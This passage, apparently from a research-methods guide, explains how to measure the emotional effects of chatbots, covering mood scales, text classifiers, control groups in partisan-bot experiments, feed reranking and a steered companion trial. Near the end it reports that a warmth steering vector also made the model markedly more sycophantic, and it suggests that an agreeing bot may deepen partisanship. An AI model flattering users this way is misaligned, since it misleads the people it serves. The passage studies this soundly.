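His WHO-5 score is 52 at the start and 52 at the end.

An evaluator would conclude from the sliders alone that the chatbot improves Owen's mood by 14 points a session, and from the WHO-5 alone that it does nothing for him. The phone prompts help explain why both could be right. Before he had a chatbot, Owen's mood already recovered by 6 points between six and ten o'clock, so part of the improvement would have happened anyway. The rest is gone by morning, and his afternoon mood is slightly worse than before he had the chatbot. That could be chance, or he could be spending his afternoons waiting for nine o'clock.

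It is fair to conclude that Owen gets a short lift in mood but no lasting gain. The lift may still be worth having, just as a good film can be worth watching without raising anyone's wellbeing a month later. But a company would be wrong to advertise the 14 points as an improvement in wellbeing. In a real study, Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, with better mood in the moment but no gain in emotional or social health after a month.

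### When good or bad is not enough

A single scale from bad to good can show that people feel better, but not which feelings have changed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an app for students, used a scale that measures calm, wellbeing, vigour, depression, anxiety and anger separately. The app seemed to improve positive feelings, especially quieter ones such as calm, more than it reduced distress.

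In politics the differences matter more. Kasper and colleagues' surveys showed that ratings of valence and arousal can't separate anger from fear, yet the usual account in political psychology gives each emotion its own causes and results:

| Emotion | Typical cause | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | A sense of injustice | Confrontation |
| Anxiety | An uncertain threat | Caution and a search for information |
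| Disgust | A sense of moral contamination | Avoidance |
| Enthusiasm | Success for one's own side | Campaigning, and sticking with familiar loyalties |

Disgust gets less attention than anger, but a set of experiments by Melissa Pavetich and Sofia Stathi in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* suggests it deserves more. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds a specific emotional route from feeling humanized to political compromise*, describes the five experiments, which had 1,541 participants in Britain, the United States and Canada. In the first, 353 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties read invented social media posts, supposedly by supporters of the other party. Some of the posts called the reader's party sophisticated, and others called its supporters animals and brutes. Participants then rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

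| | Read humanizing posts | Read dehumanizing posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, disgust | 2.14 | 3.21 | 1.07 |
| Labour, anger | 1.94 | 2.61 | 0.67 |
| Conservative, disgust | 1.68 | 3.09 | 1.41 |
| Conservative, anger | 1.64 | 2.77 | 1.13 |

People who felt humanized also became more willing to negotiate and compromise. Pavetich and Stathi conclude that this was mainly because these people felt less disgust, and that anger and empathy did not explain it.

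The evidence that the posts had an effect is fairly strong because the researchers assigned them at random. The evidence for the role of disgust is weaker because they did not assign disgust, and anger fell too. That conclusion depends on a statistical analysis of which feeling best accounts for the link. Something else the posts changed, such as trust, could have both reduced disgust and made people more willing to compromise. The first experiment also had no neutral group, so we can't tell from it whether kind posts helped or insulting ones did harm. The next experiment added a neutral group and a measure of empathy.

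Other studies also find that disgust matters, but alongside other emotions. *Moral disagreements* (2026) found that people who intended to respond constructively in arguments about issues such as transgender rights felt more empathy and less disgust and anger. Thomson's *Discrete Emotions Towards Leaders and Partisan Affect* (2026) used surveys from Argentina, Chile, Italy, Portugal and Spain and found that disgust toward a party's leader was a particularly stable predictor of dislike for its supporters, while fear seemed to matter more in uncertain times. It also found signs that shared disgust at a leader can draw a person's own side together, which is a reason to measure disgust in studies of in-group bonding. *The disappointing (not hateful) divide* compares six negative emotions and argues for including disappointment, which most questionnaires leave out. People feel disappointed in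 opponents they expected better from, so disappointment may leave more room for repairing relations than hatred does.

A political chatbot study should therefore ask about anger, anxiety, disgust, disappointment and enthusiasm separately, and specify whom each emotion is directed at. Disgust needs more than one question, because people often say "disgusted" when they mean "outraged". In research described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, people rated how disgusted, grossed out and nauseated they felt at pictures of political opponents, and answered separate questions about anger and moral disapproval. If someone reports more disgust after using a chatbot but no more nausea, they may just be angry.

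### Estimating mood from messages

Asking people how they feel is slow, but AI companies already have users' messages to analyze. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced 25 OpenAI classifiers that use a language model to flag conversations with signs of states such as loneliness and dependence. The classifiers detect language that suggests a feeling, but people use such language for many reasons. For example, a novelist who wants help with a lonely character might set off the loneliness classifier.

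Several studies have compared text with what the writers said they felt. In Quan and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated users' feelings from their accounts of daily events. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) tested GPT-4o and an older classifier on disputes. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* compared the positivity of people's writing with their usual mood, and *From Affect to Values* compared text with how people said they had felt over the past month.

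| Score from text | Self-report | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimate of valence | Valence at that moment | 0.67 |
| Word list's estimate of valence | Valence at that moment | 0.32 |
| Claude's estimate of arousal | Arousal at that moment | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's anger score | Frustration in the dispute | 0.54 |
| Older classifier's anger score | Frustration in the dispute | 0.29 |
| Positivity of writing | Usual mood | 0.40 and 0.25 (two studies) |
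| Positive feeling in text | Positive feeling over the past month | 0.18 |

Good language models are therefore fairly accurate at detecting whether someone feels good or bad, but much less accurate at detecting how stirred up the person is. Eight of Quan and colleagues' 19 participants said the companion was wrong about how strongly they felt. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

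An evaluator also needs to know how feelings change, which is harder to measure. The positivity of people's writing was related to their usual mood but not to how strongly they reacted to events. In Quan and colleagues' study, participants' own arousal ratings rose by 0.33 points over a session. The companion's estimates of arousal were 0.13 points too low for the start and 1.10 too low for the end. An evaluator using only these estimates would have concluded that arousal fell by about 0.6 points and that the companion calmed people down.

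Better models may not solve this, because people may not show what they feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. Human observers' ratings did not agree with the speakers' on arousal at all, and agreed only moderately on valence (at best 0.35, where 1 is perfect). Models trained on observers' labels did about as badly, but they did much better on valence, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, when the subject mattered a lot to the speaker personally. A classifier may therefore be more reliable for a chat about a divorce than for one about tax policy.

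Checking whether a classifier's labels look right is also a poor test of whether they match the emotions writers report. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), expert coders chose between the emotion a writer had reported and the one a model had predicted. They preferred the model's in 43.7 per cent of cases and the writer's in 40.0 per cent. Classifiers that give each message only one label also lose information. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), writers reported two or more emotions in 62 per cent of the posts that expressed any.

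The worst errors occur when the tone of a message reflects why someone is writing rather than how the conversation affects them. Suppose a woman whose father has died tells a chatbot about the funeral. Every message is sad, but she feels better for having written them. A classifier would score the session as very negative, and a chatbot that is good at comforting people might look harmful because grieving people choose it. The opposite error can occur when someone thanks the chatbot politely and closes it feeling no better.

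People also adjust their writing to the software. One participant in Quan and colleagues' study softened her wording because the companion exaggerated her feelings, and another learned to state her feelings explicitly. A classifier could record either adjustment as a change of mood.

### Voices, faces, heart rates and usage logs

Bodily signals have the same problem of interpretation as words, even though they seem more objective. The voice model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested had learned how people sound to others. It agreed fairly well with listeners about how emotionally aroused a speaker was (0.48), but hardly at all with the speakers themselves (0.03).

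Facial expressions are hard to fake for a whole session. Researchers studying disgust at political opponents rated participants' expressions and also asked them questions. This is the right way to use a facial measure, because a frown at a screen could mean anger at Democrats, concentration or trouble reading the text.

Heart rate rises with excitement, fear and physical exertion. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of two chatbots for managing stress, found that users of both felt better and calmer after conversations. Among 30 people with wearable sensors, heart rate averaged 76.4 beats a minute during conversations, about 4 beats lower than in the hours before and after. The study rightly does not attribute the difference to the chatbots, since people usually sit still to type. The sensors also covered only 107 conversations, compared with 290 of the hours before and after, so the averages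 come partly from different occasions.

Usage logs are the easiest data to collect but the least direct measure of mood. A user might open an AI companion more often because it cheers them up, because they are getting lonelier, or because they are home with a cold. In a two-week study by Quan and colleagues, participants wrote shorter messages over time, but they used the companion about as often as before and rated it as more helpful. The shorter messages may therefore not have meant that they were losing interest. Before using logs to measure mood, researchers have to compare them with mood ratings from the same people over the same days.

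### Asking again and again

Self-reports are still the best measure of how people feel, but asking for them repeatedly may change people's moods by drawing attention to them. The evidence is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* had people report their feelings for seven days and found no general rise or fall, although an earlier study had found changes in happiness. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people became clearer about what they were feeling over time, however often the researchers prompted them. Someone who learns to tell tiredness from sadness may change their answers without feeling any different. A comparison group that gets the same prompts removes most of this problem.

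People also tire of the questions. They skip prompts, or leave both sliders in the middle to finish quickly. Skipped prompts distort the results more if people skip them when they are miserable, because the average mood then looks too cheerful. Researchers should keep each prompt under half a minute and compare how many prompts each group misses. If the chatbot's users answer 80 per cent of prompts and the comparison group answers 60 per cent, a difference in mood between them is hard to trust.

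The trap most likely to produce a false success is drift back toward the average. People tend to open a support chatbot when they feel worse than usual, and they would usually feel closer to normal a little later whatever they did. With no help at all, the expected second rating is:

second rating = usual average + r × (first rating − usual average)

Suppose Owen's ratings average 51 and the correlation r between one rating and the next is 0.6. If he opens the chatbot on a bad evening, when his rating is 31, his expected rating afterwards is 51 + 0.6 × (31 − 51) = 39. We would expect this 8-point rise even if the chatbot had no effect.

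Quan and colleagues' results show how this can mislead. Sessions that began in a low mood ended 1.34 points higher, and sessions that began in a high mood ended 0.11 points lower. Valence rose by 0.53 points over all sessions, and subtracting that from both figures leaves a rise of 0.82 and a fall of 0.63, which is about what drift would produce. The companion may therefore have given everyone the same small lift, rather than helping people most when they felt worst. Even this lift is uncertain, because people started more than half of the sessions when something had happened, and there was no comparison group.

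Several mood ratings from ordinary days before the study give a better baseline than one rating from the day someone felt bad enough to sign up. The study still needs a comparison group whose members start in equally bad moods and answer the same questions at the same times.

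## Testing a single conversation or a changed feed

If Ruth's rating of Democrats rises after a chat, researchers can find out why only by comparing her with people who had just part of her experience. The conclusion they can draw depends on what those people did.

### A bot that plays the other side

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In the simplest one, 500 Democrats and Republicans rated their warmth toward the other party before and after spending ten minutes asking a GPT-4o chatbot about environmental policy. The chatbot had instructions to answer as an ordinary supporter of the other party. Average warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points, from 29.3 to 33.7. Warmth toward participants' own party fell by about 1 point, so most of the fall in polarization came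 from warmer feelings toward the other party. Only 49 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans gave the other party a higher rating after the chat, and most of the rest gave the same rating as before.

Participants also guessed how much a typical supporter of the other party cares about the environment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats put Republicans at 2.16, while Republicans' own answers averaged 3.73. The researchers gave the Republican bot the same questions, and it scored 3.08. The bot was more extreme than real Republicans but closer to their average than the Democrats' guesses were, and those guesses became more accurate after the Democrats talked to the bot.

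Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more (a correlation of 0.22). This fits the view that people dislike opponents partly because they misjudge what opponents believe. But corrected beliefs can't fully explain the warming, because Republicans also felt warmer after the chat, by about 3.5 points, and their warming was unrelated to how much their guesses improved.

This study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the bot caused the 4.3-point rise. Rating Republicans a second time probably doesn't explain the rise by itself, because averages from a later study in the series imply that people who had chatted about pets rated Republicans about a point lower the second time. Ruling out other explanations would require a control group in the same experiment.

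### Cats, dogs and Space Invaders

An active control is a comparison group that does something similar but without the element being tested. Lira Luttges and colleagues used two in an experiment with 679 Democrats. Participants spent ten minutes chatting with a bot that played a Republican, chatting with a bot that argued about whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. All of them then rated Republicans.

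| Group | Average warmth toward Republicans | What the comparison with the Republican bot rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Republican bot | 29.2 | |
| Cats-and-dogs bot | 17.0 | That chatting with any AI has the same effect |
| Space Invaders | 17.1 | That ten minutes of any activity has the same effect |

The control groups' ratings were almost identical, so chatting with an AI about a neutral subject seems to do nothing for feelings about Republicans.

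Unlike the other groups, the Republican-bot group also thought about the environment, a subject on which Republicans are more moderate than Democrats believe, and played the part of a non-partisan policy researcher, which may encourage an open mind. Either difference could account for some of the 12 points. To test this, researchers could have another group play the same part and read a page of survey results about Republicans' views. If that group also averaged 29, the conversation would have had no effect beyond the information it gave.

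Participants in this experiment rated Republicans only after the task, so the comparison relies on random assignment to make the groups alike at the start. Excluding participants can make the groups differ again. The researchers dropped 74 of their 753 recruits for reasons such as switching browser tabs more than twice during the task, which left 198 people in the Republican-bot group, 244 in the cats-and-dogs group and 237 in the game group. If the groups started out equal, the Republican-bot group lost about a fifth of its members and the others lost 3 and 6 per cent. Perhaps people playing a policy researcher switched tabs to look things up.

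Here the exclusions can't explain the result. Even if all 53 missing people had rated Republicans at 0, their group would have averaged 23, still 6 points above the controls. But the same exclusions could easily have explained a difference of 2 or 3 points. Researchers should report exclusions separately for each group and avoid exclusion rules that depend on what people do during the treatment.

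The control bot's manner matters as well as its subject. The researchers instructed the cats-and-dogs bot to debate and look for points of disagreement. For two later studies, they rewrote the partisan bot's instructions to make it warm and self-deprecating, admit where its own side goes wrong, and acknowledge what is reasonable about the other side's views, but they left the control bot as it was. A language model that scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 rated the partisan bot as friendlier than the control bot by 0.4 to 0.5 points in those two studies, but not in the Space Invaders experiment.

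The later studies therefore partly compare a charming bot with an argumentative one. Their partisan bot is also unusually conciliatory, so the results may not apply to a bot that sounds like the average Republican online.

### A choice with a cost

Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, so Lira Luttges and colleagues also gave people a choice that did. In this study, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes either discussing immigration with a bot from the other party or talking with the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death, and they had to do whichever they chose.

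In the partisan-bot group, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the control group. The odds of choosing it were 1.33 times as high after the partisan bot (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.71). The effect was clearer among Republicans than Democrats, but the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the bot affected more than survey answers. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because people may choose or decline the conversation for other reasons. They may feel better prepared to talk politics after discussing immigration, or be tired of arguing after a debate about cats. Some people who don't much mind talking to opponents could still have chosen the conversation to please the researchers.

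The same unpleasant task can also measure how strongly people want to avoid opponents. In another of the five studies, 608 people chose repeatedly between a three-minute political conversation and some number of minutes writing about death. The number changed after each choice until they found the two equally bad. On average, that point was 9.65 minutes of writing for a conversation with a human opponent and 5.06 minutes for one with a bot.

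The mean for a human opponent was almost twice the mean for a bot, but the medians were close, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. Most of the difference in means came from a minority who would do a lot to avoid a human opponent, while the typical participant hardly cared which it was. Researchers who use this measure should report both the mean and the median.

### Separating party from opinion

A bot that plays an opponent usually differs from the user in both party and opinion. Kim and colleagues varied party and opinion separately. Their 1,983 participants each chose a political issue, wrote their position on it, and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The bot posed as a supporter of the participant's party (an ally) or of the other party (an opponent), and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position.

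The researchers used the group that chatted with an agreeing ally as the baseline, because most political conversations are between people who share a party and an opinion. The table shows how many points the other groups' ratings differed from the baseline group's after the chat.

| Bot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing ally | −2.28 | No clear difference | −3.12 |
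| Agreeing opponent | −1.03 | +4.27 | −5.29 |
| Disagreeing opponent | No clear difference | +2.28 | −3.02 |

The disagreeing ally reduced polarization mainly by making people cooler toward their own party. The agreeing opponent reduced it more, mainly by making people warmer toward the other party. Participants' positions on the issue didn't become clearly more moderate or more extreme in any group.

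The choice of baseline leaves a large question open, because every participant had a political chat. In a second analysis, Kim and colleagues looked at how each group changed from before the chat to after it:

| Bot | Change in the gap | Difference from the agreeing ally |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing ally | +1.76 | |
| Disagreeing ally | −0.97 | −2.73 |
| Agreeing opponent | −2.99 | −4.75 |
| Disagreeing opponent | −0.87 | −2.63 |

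Polarization rose in the baseline group, and that rise accounts for about two thirds of the apparent effect of the disagreeing ally and more than a third of the apparent effect of the agreeing opponent.

An agreeing ally may make people more partisan. In that case, much of the apparent benefit of disagreement is actually harm done by a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear. Alternatively, writing down a strong opinion may have made everyone more partisan, and the other three bots then reversed the effect. A fifth group that wrote down a position and then chatted about something else could help settle this. The writing would be the more likely cause if that group's gap also grew by nearly 2 points, while the ally would be more likely if the gap stayed the same.

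Many participants also misread the bot. Only 54 per cent of the people with a disagreeing ally, and 63 per cent of those with a disagreeing opponent, said afterwards that the bot had mostly disagreed with them. All the bots had instructions to be civil, and some people may have mistaken politeness for agreement. When the researchers counted only the people who had read the bot correctly, the disagreeing opponent's effect shrank from 3.02 to 1.81 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

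That check is useful, but people who notice polite disagreement may differ from people who don't, so dropping those who miss it means the groups are no longer random. It is safer to test the bots on a few dozen people first and make the disagreement plainer if they miss it.

Another of the study's outcomes shows how a question can itself create a difference between groups. People who had talked to an opponent were less willing to have further political discussions than people who had talked to an agreeing ally. But the question asked about discussions with the group that the bot represented, so some people were answering about allies and others about opponents. Most partisans probably preferred talking to allies before the study began. Lira Luttges and colleagues avoided this problem by offering everyone in their study the same choice of whether to talk to an opponent.

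### Control groups that discuss the same subject

Comparing a political chat with a chat about pets doesn't control for the effect of talking about politics. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) addressed this in the first of its two experiments by having both groups discuss US support for Ukraine. The 811 participants talked to GPT-4o for six minutes. One group's bot tried to move participants toward the middle position of keeping support at its current level, and the other group's bot was meant to be neutral.

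The persuasive bot moved participants 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the control bot did. It made no clear difference to how much participants liked people with very different opinions on Ukraine, or to whether they thought such people shared their moral values. Participants did report understanding those people better.

However, the control bot's instructions were to make participants feel validated and more confident in their opinions. This may not have affected the opinions much, since liberals and conservatives in the control group stayed as far apart as before. But it makes the result for understanding harder to interpret, because the persuasive bot may have helped people understand their opponents, or the control bot may have made them less inclined to try. A better control bot would ask questions about Ukraine and neither praise nor challenge the answers.

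Walter's second experiment, on immigration, had 838 participants. Some talked to a persuasive AI, some talked to a human who could earn $1 for changing the participant's mind, and some read a list of arguments. The human and the AI could draw on the same list. The three did not differ significantly in how far they moved opinions.

Only the AI chat made people more likely to think that opponents shared their moral values. Participants also played a dictator game with someone of the opposite opinion, and none of the treatments significantly changed how much they gave. These results suggest but do not establish that people spoke more kindly of their opponents without treating them any better.

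The experiment had no untreated group, and participants played the game only after the treatment, so it can show whether one treatment led to more giving than another, but not whether all three increased giving. The change in perceived moral similarity is also uncertain, because the AI in the Ukraine experiment produced no such change.

The recruitment platform required Walter to warn people if they were going to chat with another human. Before the chats began, those people's ratings already differed from the other groups' in warmth toward opponents, perceived moral similarity and willingness to compromise. Expecting to talk to an opponent was apparently enough to change how they felt.

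Walter adjusts for the first ratings, but that may not solve the problem. Suppose the warning makes Ruth nervous and her rating of Democrats drops from 20 to 15. The conversation goes fine, she relaxes, and her rating returns to 20. The study would record a 5-point improvement, though she feels the same about Democrats as before she signed up. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the first ratings before they tell participants what they will do.

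*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) used a control group that did the same mental work without an AI. The researchers asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own opinion, either in a dialogue with a chatbot or in an essay. They measured the gap between people's opinions of their own side and of the other side.

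When people argued for their own opinion, the chatbot seemed to narrow the gap more than the essay did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The chatbot had no clear advantage when they argued against their opinion (p = 0.681). Only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Comparing a chatbot with an essay is still a good test of whether the AI matters, because a company that credits its chatbot with reducing hostility should be able to show that it works better than writing an essay.

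### When participants guess the purpose

In the studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, people who talked to the partisan bot were told to learn how the other side thinks, and then they rated the other side. This could produce a demand effect, in which people give warmer ratings because they guess that the researchers hope for them. An active control doesn't remove this effect, because people who have just argued about cats have no reason to make that guess.

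This was less of a problem for Kim and colleagues, because all their participants did the same task. Someone whose opponent agreed with them might have guessed that the study was about polarization. But people would have distorted the comparison only if they had also guessed which kind of bot the researchers expected to work best and adjusted their answers to match.

Kim and colleagues also cite research by Mummolo and Peterson, who told people the purpose of survey experiments and found that this hardly changed the results. Even paying people to give the expected answer didn't reliably change them. This is reassuring about surveys, but people may want to be nice more after a friendly bot has spent ten minutes explaining itself than after reading a paragraph of text.

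Researchers can also use a cover story. Zhu and colleagues described their study as collecting data to train AI, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. This gives participants a believable reason to write political arguments, but it may be less convincing once they have rated their opponents a second time.

Each of these methods deals with part of the problem:

| Method | How it helps | What it leaves open |
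|---|---|---|
| Same task in every group | All participants get similar hints. | They may still guess which version should work. |
| Cover story | Participants look for the purpose in the wrong place. | Repeated questions can give it away. |
| Costly choice | Pleasing the researcher has a price. | The price may be low, and people may have other reasons for the choice. |
| Delayed measure | The wish to please has time to fade. | Real feelings fade too. |
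| Disguised follow-up | Participants don't connect the questions with the chat. | It can't show what they felt on the day. |

Walter's follow-up to the Ukraine experiment is a good model for the last of these. It went out about a month later under a different researcher's name, with a new layout, new colours and extra questions on other subjects. About 70 per cent of the original participants took part, and the persuasive bot's effect on opinions was still statistically significant. People who did not know that the survey was connected with the chatbot had no reason to please its designer. However, the main question was about support for Ukraine, so the follow-up offers this reassurance about opinions but not about feelings.

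Researchers can also measure the demand effect directly. They could tell a random third of each group that they expect warmer ratings after the chat, tell another third that they expect colder ones, and tell the rest nothing. If the ratings from the first two subgroups are nearly the same, participants aren't trying very hard to please the researchers. If they differ by 8 points, a treatment effect of 5 points could easily come from participants being polite.

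### A week later and a month later

To test how long the warmth lasts, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with either a Republican bot or, as a control, the cats-and-dogs bot. Immediately afterward, the Republican-bot group was 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group, after adjusting for their earlier ratings. A week later, when 84 per cent of participants came back, the difference was 1.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 2.47), though other analyses of the same data show a small lasting effect.

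Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and presented their second survey as an unrelated study. None of the effects on warmth or on the gap was still detectable. For the agreeing opponent, the estimate had fallen from 5.29 points to 1.23, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the lasting effect could be zero or as large as 3 points. But people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought that their own party's supporters were further from their position on the issue.

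The first ratings could have been sincere even though the effect faded. A demand effect would disappear once people had forgotten the study, but so would a real warm feeling after a week of ordinary political news. An effect that survives in a disguised follow-up is good evidence against a demand effect.

Two measurements are also too few to show much about how quickly the warmth faded. It fell from 9.75 points to 1.03 in a week. It could have halved about every two days, or dropped to about 1 point by the first night and stayed there. The difference affects whether a chat on Monday could change how someone treats a colleague on Tuesday.

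More follow-ups would help, but asking the same people every day would remind them of the study. A better design gives each participant one follow-up, after a delay chosen at random from, say, one, three, seven and 28 days. The averages for the four delays show how the effect fades. Each average comes from only a quarter of the participants, so the study has to be larger.

Effects may also appear late. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who argued against their own opinion with the chatbot became slightly more inclined to see things from other people's point of view in the two weeks between sessions, but not during the sessions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the essay group used for comparison had only ten people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

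Researchers often compare thermometer results to years of change in national animosity, but this comparison needs care because the effects fade. Lira Luttges and colleagues equate their 4.3-point rise with reversing eight years of growing animosity, and Kim and colleagues equate a two-point shift with about three years. The national change has lasted, while most of the warmth from a single chat seems to be gone in a week. A fairer description would give both the size of the effect and how long it lasted.

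### Changing what people see in a feed

People see their social media feeds many times a day without being asked to learn from them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents. It then reordered participants' feeds to show them more or fewer of these posts. The experiment lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants.

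People who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more became colder. Both changes were a little over 2 points on a feeling thermometer, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder straight away.

The two-point effect was smaller than that of the partisan bots, but the studies took place under different conditions. People gave the bots their full attention for five or ten minutes and submitted their ratings immediately afterwards. The extension changed only the order of posts in feeds that people were reading for their own reasons, while they were also exposed to the rest of a presidential campaign. An effect found under those conditions is more likely to occur in ordinary life. The study's purpose was also harder to guess from the treatment itself, because a feed with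 a few more or fewer angry posts still looks normal.

This realism makes it harder for researchers to tell what caused the change. When hostile posts move down, other posts take their place, which might be jokes, sport or calmer politics. People might feel warmer because they see less hostility, because they see less politics of any kind, or because they enjoy the replacements. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add a group whose feeds have the same number of non-hostile political posts moved down.

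It also matters whom the posts attack. Ruth might become colder toward Democrats after reading a post that calls them traitors, because she believes it, or after reading one that calls Republicans traitors, because it offends her. To learn which kind of post has more effect, researchers would need an extension that moves the two kinds up or down separately rather than together.

A field experiment also can't control how much of the treatment each person gets. Someone who scrolls for three hours a day sees far more of the changed feed than someone who checks it briefly at lunch. Comparing heavy and light users doesn't isolate the feed's effect, because heavy users may differ in other ways. A browser extension may also miss what people read in the app on their phones, and people who agree to install one may not be typical users.

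Showing people more of the other side's views has had worse results than showing them less hostility. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on Twitter (now X). One replaced people's feeds with feeds that leaned the other way. Engagement rose, but people didn't report understanding the other side any better. The other recommended accounts from the opposing side, and users became less willing to talk to someone from that side. A platform therefore can't assume that a more balanced feed will reduce hostility.

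### Posts that an AI writes

In the X experiment, the AI ranked posts but didn't write them. Much less is known about how AI-written political messages affect feelings. Walter cites work by Bai and colleagues in which short texts written by language models changed people's views on policy. But Argyle and colleagues' results on immigration show that a change in opinion doesn't necessarily bring more respect for opponents.

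Pavetich and Stathi's experiments on disgust suggest that the wording of a post can quickly change people's feelings, and language models can produce insults and compliments in any quantity. The experiments don't show whether such posts have the same effect in a real feed, where people can scroll past them, or whether the effect changes when readers know that an AI wrote them.

A browser extension could test how people's feelings are affected by a post's wording and by being told that AI wrote it. With participants' consent, a language model could rewrite a random half of the hostile posts in their feeds, keeping the argument and removing the insults. The author, subject and opinion would stay the same, so any difference in feelings between the original and rewritten posts would have to come from the wording. To test the effect of being told that AI wrote a post, researchers could show all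 participants the same AI-written posts but label them as AI-written for only half.

In the label test, people who see one post labelled as AI-written may assume that the unlabelled posts come from humans, or they may start to suspect all of them. The researchers would therefore have to label either all or none of the AI-written posts each participant sees, and ask at the end how many of the posts the participant thought an AI had written.

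## Following people who use an AI companion for weeks

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. A single chat lasts minutes, and most of its effect on feelings seems to fade within weeks, but many people return to the same chatbot every day. The effects of daily use could build up slowly or fade as the novelty wears off, and researchers need to follow the same people for weeks to find out which happens.

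### Lonely people and their companions

Surveys of users are quicker, but they can't establish cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

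An invented example shows how misleading such a link can be. In a town of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people try an AI companion, but only a quarter of the others do.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Users are twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the chatbots had no effect. Even if the companions had ended the loneliness of 30 of the 150 lonely users, 37 per cent of users would still be lonely, and comparing them with non-users would make a helpful product look harmful.

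Surveying the same people twice can't fully separate a chatbot's effects from those of other events in their lives. Owen, the invented man with a companion chatbot, might have downloaded it the week his girlfriend moved out, and he would probably be lonelier a month later with or without it. Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot.

### Setting the dose inside the model

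Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most detailed trial of this kind. In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking the AI was, whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier chats. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, talks about its supposed feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding AI is formal and cold.

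Kirk and colleagues adjusted the warmth of Llama 3.1 70B by changing its activations, whereas researchers usually change a chatbot's manner with written instructions. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model makes from text and transforms in many layers before it produces the next word. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold responses to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely.

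Researchers multiply the vector by a number, called the dose, before adding it to the model's activations. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), instead of thousands, and the vector was (0.4, −0.2, 0.6). A dose of 0.5 would change the activations to (2.2, 4.9, 1.3). The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In an earlier test, 297 people found the model warmer and barely less coherent as the dose rose.

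Steering also stops participants from changing their own treatment. In simulated conversations, the researchers had users ask the AI to act like a close friend, or more like a tool. These requests shifted models with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25. However, this test used stronger doses (−1.5 and 1.5) than the trial did.

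The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. The warmer models in the trial probably agreed with people more too, so warmth alone may not explain their effects.

Kirk and colleagues matched the timing of each measure to how quickly they expected it to change:

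| When | What participants rated or did |
|---|---|
| Before and after each chat | Mood (only people who discussed emotional topics) |
| After each chat | How likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was |
| Every Friday | Sadness that the week's chats were over, feeling understood, reliance on the AI, comfort with sharing personal thoughts |
| Start and end of the month | Wellbeing, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection; likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future |
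| Very end | An optional goodbye to the AI |

About 90 per cent of the people who started the chats were still taking part at the end, and the dropout rate didn't differ between the groups, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison much.

### What changed over the month

The main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones. All ratings in this table run from 0 to 100, except the two health scores.

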